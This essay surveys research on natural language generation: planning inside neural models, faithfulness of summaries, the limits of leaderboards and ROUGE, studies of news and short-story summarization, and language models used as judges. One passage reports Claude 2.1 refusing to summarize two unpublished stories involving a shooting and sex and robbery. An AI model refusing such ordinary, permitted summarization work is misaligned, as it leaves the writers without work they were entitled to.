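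The equation for neural generation also leaves open the possibility that a network plans without a separate component. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a case of this in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using tools that trace how concepts inside the network affect one another and the output. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model identifies possible rhyme words before it starts a line of verse, and these then shape the whole line. In the example reported in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the first line ended in "grab it", and the word "rabbit" was already active at the line break.

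One of the researchers gave a simpler example in a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. When Claude is asked what to call someone who studies the stars, it answers "An astronomer". It has to select "astronomer" before it writes the article, because the noun determines whether the article is "A" or "An". The researcher called this planning on a very small scale, and pointed out that learning to predict the next word is enough to encourage it.

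So neural generators can plan. This is consistent with the remark tayciryahmed reports, which was about long texts. A line of verse is only a few words long, and the rhyme leaves few candidates for the last word. A generator writing a game report has to keep dozens of facts in order over several paragraphs, which the rhyme experiment did not test.

Planning ahead does not make a text true either. A network could plan the phrase "third straight win" before generating the first word of the sentence, and the streak would still be made up. TEXT was faithful because its plan could contain only facts from the pool, a restriction that does not apply to a plan formed inside a network.

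Van Miltenburg and Lin describe systems that write thousands of words, including one that drafts entire scientific papers from experimental results and other structured material. In 2025, they still regarded coherence and structure as a significant challenge in long texts. Good long texts for training are scarce, and the logic and narrative flow of longer texts are harder to judge, which makes it harder to train a model on people's preferences.

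They also describe chain-of-thought prompting, which can improve results on complex writing tasks by having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps bring back something like a readable plan, but the model generates them like any other text, so they can also contain invented content. And as Adams and colleagues found in their experiments, a network may depart from a plan even when it has one.

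Van Miltenburg and Lin could not name a method that guarantees fluent and fully factual text. For automatically written news stories, they still considered rules and templates the most reliable. They add that even these can misrepresent the facts, because a program may misread raw data such as sensor signals, and any program that selects facts leaves some out.

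## How to measure progress and which problems to choose

Researchers need a way to measure whether generators have become more faithful or better at planning. By 2020 they usually used a leaderboard. McKeown complained in the keynote that benchmarks mainly cover the common cases (the head), while the hard cases are in the tail.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, of which 950 are common and 50 are rare. The numbers are invented.

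| System | Common items right | Rare items right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 931 of 950 (98%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 94.1% |
| B | 912 of 950 (96%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 94.2% |

On a leaderboard these systems are practically tied, although B gets three times as many rare items right. The overall score is a weighted average:

score = 0.95 × accuracy on common items + 0.05 × accuracy on rare items

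A gain of one point on the common items therefore counts as much as a gain of 19 points on the rare ones. A's developers can regain first place by getting two more common items right, without improving on the rare ones. B's lead is also too small to be meaningful. With 1,000 items, the standard error of a score near 94% is about 0.75 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.1, though it is unlikely to produce the gap on the rare items.

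A may still be the better choice for a company whose customers mostly ask ordinary questions, because it makes only 19 mistakes on common items while B makes 38. The overall scores don't show this difference.

Bonnie Webber gave related advice when McKeown interviewed her for the same meeting. According to the notes that TOPBOTS republished, she stressed looking at the data and analyzing a model's errors. She added that even checking precision and recall separately, and not just the combined F1 score, would help. Precision (P) is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the right answers that it finds. F1 combines them:

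F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, and so does a program with those numbers swapped. In summarization, the first would leave out more of the important points, and the second would make more things up. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), a study from McKeown's group, treats coverage as recall and faithfulness as precision, and reports that metrics for one do not capture the other.

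Researchers can also build a test specifically for the tail. The overall best paper at ACL 2020, by Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced CheckList, which borrows the idea of unit tests from software engineering. As tayciryahmed describes it, users fill in templates to produce large numbers of test cases easily. Researchers could expand the 50 rare items in the example to 500 and score them separately.

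### What leaderboards are good for

The field has worked without scores before. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) found that none of the 25 papers at the 1990 international conference on language generation included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Researchers defended their systems with linguistic or engineering arguments, for instance that a grammar handled long-distance dependencies better.

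A newcomer with an unfashionable method has little chance in such a field. Church and Liberman report that, in private discussions, people blamed the slow acceptance of neural networks on the lack of any way to check whether they were a good idea. Shared benchmarks provided a way to check. Private conversations are thin evidence, but the explanation is plausible. It is also a problem for critics of leaderboards, because without shared benchmarks researchers might have taken longer to accept the successes that McKeown credited to neural networks.

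In *Andrew Ng with Kathleen McKeown*, Ng said he respected people who raise a score by half a point, because that hopefully advances the whole field, and he saw room for both benchmarks and new problems. McKeown answered that fewer people are willing to take up new problems. A paper on a new task has no benchmark and no earlier system to beat, and reviewers struggle to judge it.

Reviewers can be just as unhelpful when they have a score to judge by. *Conference Report ACL 2025* (2025) describes a paper from its author's own group on a new way to create training data for a difficult language-analysis task. Reviewers rejected the paper mainly because the group's system scored 57%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored around 61%. The author asks whether a score of 63% would have made the idea better.

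Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, call this habit SOTA-chasing, after "state of the art". They mean publishing papers that report record scores but contribute little of lasting value. They list three drawbacks.

Church and Kordoni argue that competition crowds out cooperation. Their example is a 2019 contest built on 18 question-answering data sets, six each for training, validation and testing. The organizers published a leaderboard and congratulated the winners. If they had tried several ways of dividing up the 18 sets, they might have learned when skill at one kind of question carries over to another. Church and Kordoni prefer TREC, a long-running series of shared tests in document search, which forbids participants from explicitly advertising their results. In one TREC report, the organizers grouped the entries by method. Systems built on language models such as BERT did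 best, other neural networks came next, and traditional methods came last.

This is also a shared benchmark, and it clearly shows the merits of neural networks. Church co-wrote both papers, and his views are consistent because his objection is to organizers who report only who won.

Another harm is that people from neighboring fields stop coming. Some reviewers had begun to suggest that hand-built resources such as WordNet no longer mattered now that BERT worked so well, which discourages anyone who has spent years building one. Finally, claims of superhuman performance on unrealistic tests could raise expectations too far and cause another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, though none had arrived by late 2026.

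### News summaries and bad reference texts

McKeown's favorite example of a badly chosen problem was summarizing single news articles. She told Ng that people worked on it because the data existed, not because anyone needed it. The opening sentences of a news article make a decent summary, and for years they were hard to beat. She also doubted that half a point made any difference to a reader on ROUGE, the standard metric, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference.

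She later helped test how well this kind of evaluation worked. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had ten language models available by 2022 summarize 100 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection and 100 from the BBC collection. Three crowdworkers rated each summary. Because the original reference texts did so badly, the researchers also paid six freelance writers $4 per article to write better ones for 100 articles. The table gives average ratings across both collections.

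| Summaries | Judged faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference texts | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Instruct Davinci was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. That training mattered more than the model's size. An instruction-trained model with about 350 million parameters wrote more coherent summaries than the ordinary GPT-3 with 175 billion, which sometimes wrote text unrelated to the request.

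So for years the leaderboards had rewarded systems for resembling reference texts that readers liked less than the systems' own output. On the BBC articles, one version of ROUGE produced a ranking of the systems that had a weak negative correlation with the human ranking for faithfulness (−0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1). Showing Instruct Davinci five of the reference texts as examples also lowered its faithfulness on BBC articles from 97% to 77%. But the same metric agreed much better with human judgments of faithfulness when the researchers used the freelancers' summaries as references.

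In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, six people liked the freelancers' summaries and the model's about equally. Each person's preferences were steady, but the six barely agreed with one another. One of the six had written summaries for the study and paraphrased heavily, but still preferred the model's 57% of the time, although the model copied far more from the articles. Zhang and colleagues concluded that evaluation of single-article news summaries might be reaching its limits.

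McKeown had a point about the benchmark, but in the same study a neural generator matched paid writers on the task. Evaluators can learn little more from a test when the remaining differences are a matter of taste.

### Stories nobody had seen

McKeown's group also worked on fiction, where a summarizer has to infer things the text does not state. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine skilled writers, who supplied 25 unpublished short stories. The stories could not have been in the training data, and a perplexity check supported this. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A small Llama model's perplexity was between 9.2 and 21.6 on the stories, compared with 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*.

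GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarized the stories in December 2023 and January 2024, and each writer rated the summaries of their own work from 1 to 4. This is an unusually good test because the writers know what they meant.

| Share of summaries with full marks | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Coverage of the plot | 56% | 39% | 12% |
| Coherence | 60% | 59% | 32% |
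| Analysis of themes | 56% | 43% | 20% |

Llama was at a disadvantage because it could not process the longer stories whole and had to summarize them in pieces. Claude refused to summarize two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery.

Some of the summaries impressed the writers, and one said a model had found things in the story that they had not noticed themselves. The failures often involved subtext. In one story, "The cold settled into me" means the narrator dies on a mountain, but the summary said he or she had decided to stay at the summit. All three models also did worse with unreliable narrators. Twenty-five stories are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the kinds of mistake are informative. McKeown had asked for this kind of close reading of examples in 2020.

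Even close readers miss things. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) uses 96 model-written summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit. In a first trial, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged 97% of the summaries faithful. Workers hired through the freelance site Upwork judged 64% faithful, and the researchers judged 45% faithful.

This casts some doubt on the very high faithfulness scores in the news study, which also used Mechanical Turk workers. But those workers accepted only 37% of the original BBC reference texts, so they were not approving everything. Mistakes in news are also easier to spot than mistakes about a character's feelings.

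Three Upwork workers checked every sentence for the main labels, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. Researchers would normally treat such labels as the truth, but these were incomplete. One story opens with a narrator hoping that a woman will be his valentine. He says "Her heart was mine" and later cuts out her heart. The workers accepted a summary that described him as dreaming of finding love.

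The researchers counted an error as easy if all three workers had marked it and hard if only two had. When three of the researchers judged the summaries independently, they flagged 13 of the 14 with easy errors but only 11 of the 21 with hard ones. They also found errors that the workers had missed. A third method, in which GPT-4 suggested possible errors and people accepted or rejected them, caught 16 of the hard ones. It also produced false alarms, because people sometimes accepted suggested errors that weren't there. The researchers then merged all three sets of labels by hand.

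Automatic checks did worse, and none exceeded 70% balanced accuracy. This measure averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%. The best check missed nearly half the hard errors.

The errors also became harder to see. Of the 15 unfaithful summaries by older models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2), 9 had errors that were easy to see, compared with 5 of the 20 by newer models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3). Claude 3 had the fewest errors overall, and the workers accepted 19 of its 21 summaries.

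Work on later models suggests the problem persisted at least into 2025. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that all six models it tested hallucinated frequently when summarizing book-length texts, including GPT-4o, which was the most faithful. These models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the rates are out of date, but the remaining errors are probably still hard to find.

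### Language models as judges

If human readers are expensive and miss things, one alternative is to have another language model judge the text. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* that more papers in 2025 used model judges than human evaluation.

According to Reiter's history, by 2010 papers on summarization were expected to report ROUGE, and human evaluation had become unusual at ACL. Large language models then undermined ROUGE, which compares a text with a human-written reference, because that comparison makes little sense if the text may be better than the reference. A model may also have memorized a published test set, and crowdworkers may be using chatbots to do the rating. A language model used as a judge needs no reference text and is cheap to run.

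The *Reading Subtext* study checked such judges against the writers' ratings. Claude gave full marks for faithfulness to 85% of the summaries, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. Claude's ratings barely correlated with the writers' (0.05), and GPT-4's correlated weakly (0.37). *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested summaries of hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some model judges marked too many errors and others too few. Reiter thinks the method works well in some cases and not in others, and complains that many researchers never check whether it works in theirs.

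Reiter (2026) goes further than McKeown's reported remarks. In *Future of NLG evaluation*, he wants more study of real-world impact, more qualitative analysis of small numbers of cases, and more safety testing. The head-and-tail argument also applies to safety testing, where the stakes are higher. A medical system that gives good answers 99.9% of the time and harmful ones 0.1% of the time would top most leaderboards, but Reiter considers it unacceptable.

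His best example of impact is a 2026 study of health questions by Bean and colleagues. Language models did well when they received a description of a medical case directly, or when another model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explained themselves confusingly. No benchmark of tidy questions, however large, would have revealed this.

### Problems that do not stay unsolved

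According to tayciryahmed, McKeown urged researchers to work on problems that matter and on tasks that deep learning cannot solve. These are separate criteria, and they have not held up equally well since 2020.

Models may soon solve a task that they currently fail. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

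That took eight months, and a doctorate takes years. A student who picks a topic only because models fail at it takes a large risk. Papers that merely report such failures have the same weakness, because the next model makes them obsolete. At a panel in 2025, described in *Conference Report ACL 2025*, Ed Hovy said that papers probing what a model can do are like popcorn, which satisfies for ten minutes and leaves you empty.

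Choosing a problem because it matters seems safer. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York, McKeown's students wanted to help, and they began building systems that wrote updates as a disaster unfolded. If a commercial model could write such updates, people would still want them, and somebody would still have to check whether they were accurate and whether anyone acted on them. McKeown also told Ng that she avoids crowded topics because she likes to be first, which is hard when everybody is trying to beat the same score.

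### What universities should work on

McKeown returned to the question on 30 July 2025, in her Vienna lecture on receiving ACL's Lifetime Achievement Award. According to the abstract of *Retrospective and Future Views*, she played videos of her current students discussing their work and where they thought the field was heading, whereas in 2020 she had played clips of established researchers. She wanted academics to work on control, interpretability, small models, and ethical research with social impact, according to Columbia University's summary.

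The summary doesn't include McKeown's reasons for favoring small models, but others at the conference offered some. Mirella Lapata wanted experiments in which researchers know what went into the training data, because otherwise they cannot tell learning from memorization. Companies rarely disclose this for their largest models, and most university groups cannot afford to train large models.

A year later, Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland opened ACL's 2026 meeting with a much gloomier talk, which he described as a call to action in *A New Balancing Act* (Resnik, 2026). In his summary on Language Log, *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he says the commercial success of language models has been a "success catastrophe" for computational linguistics. In his view, new approaches have pushed aside what earlier generations learned, and researchers treat language as a way of getting information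 in and out of AI systems while neglecting it as a human phenomenon worth studying for itself. He also says the community's main purpose has shifted from adding to human knowledge to helping young members find jobs, especially in industry.

Resnik also says that papers whose only point is to use a language model and raise a score are overwhelming peer review. Another keynote speaker, Yue Zhang, wrote in the ACL (2026) program that the conference had grown more than thirtyfold in two decades. Zhang attributed much of its trouble with outdated papers and poor reviews to research on language models and to AI speeding up research.

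Mark Liberman posted Resnik's summary. He and Church had compared research communities to migrating herds, which thrive, shrink almost to nothing and grow again. When a reader asked whether AI was a passing enthusiasm in linguistics or a game-changer, Liberman replied, "Why not both?" and said the same had been true of earlier waves of statistics and logic.

Resnik already responds to this in his talk. He thinks the field has stopped swinging back and forth as it once did, because power is concentrated and the dominant methods need enormous resources. Neural networks came back partly because a few people kept working on them when they were out of fashion, which they could do on ordinary university budgets. Neither man offers figures on whether groups working on unfashionable methods can still do that today. If Resnik is right, McKeown's small models are among the few things such groups could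 afford to build.
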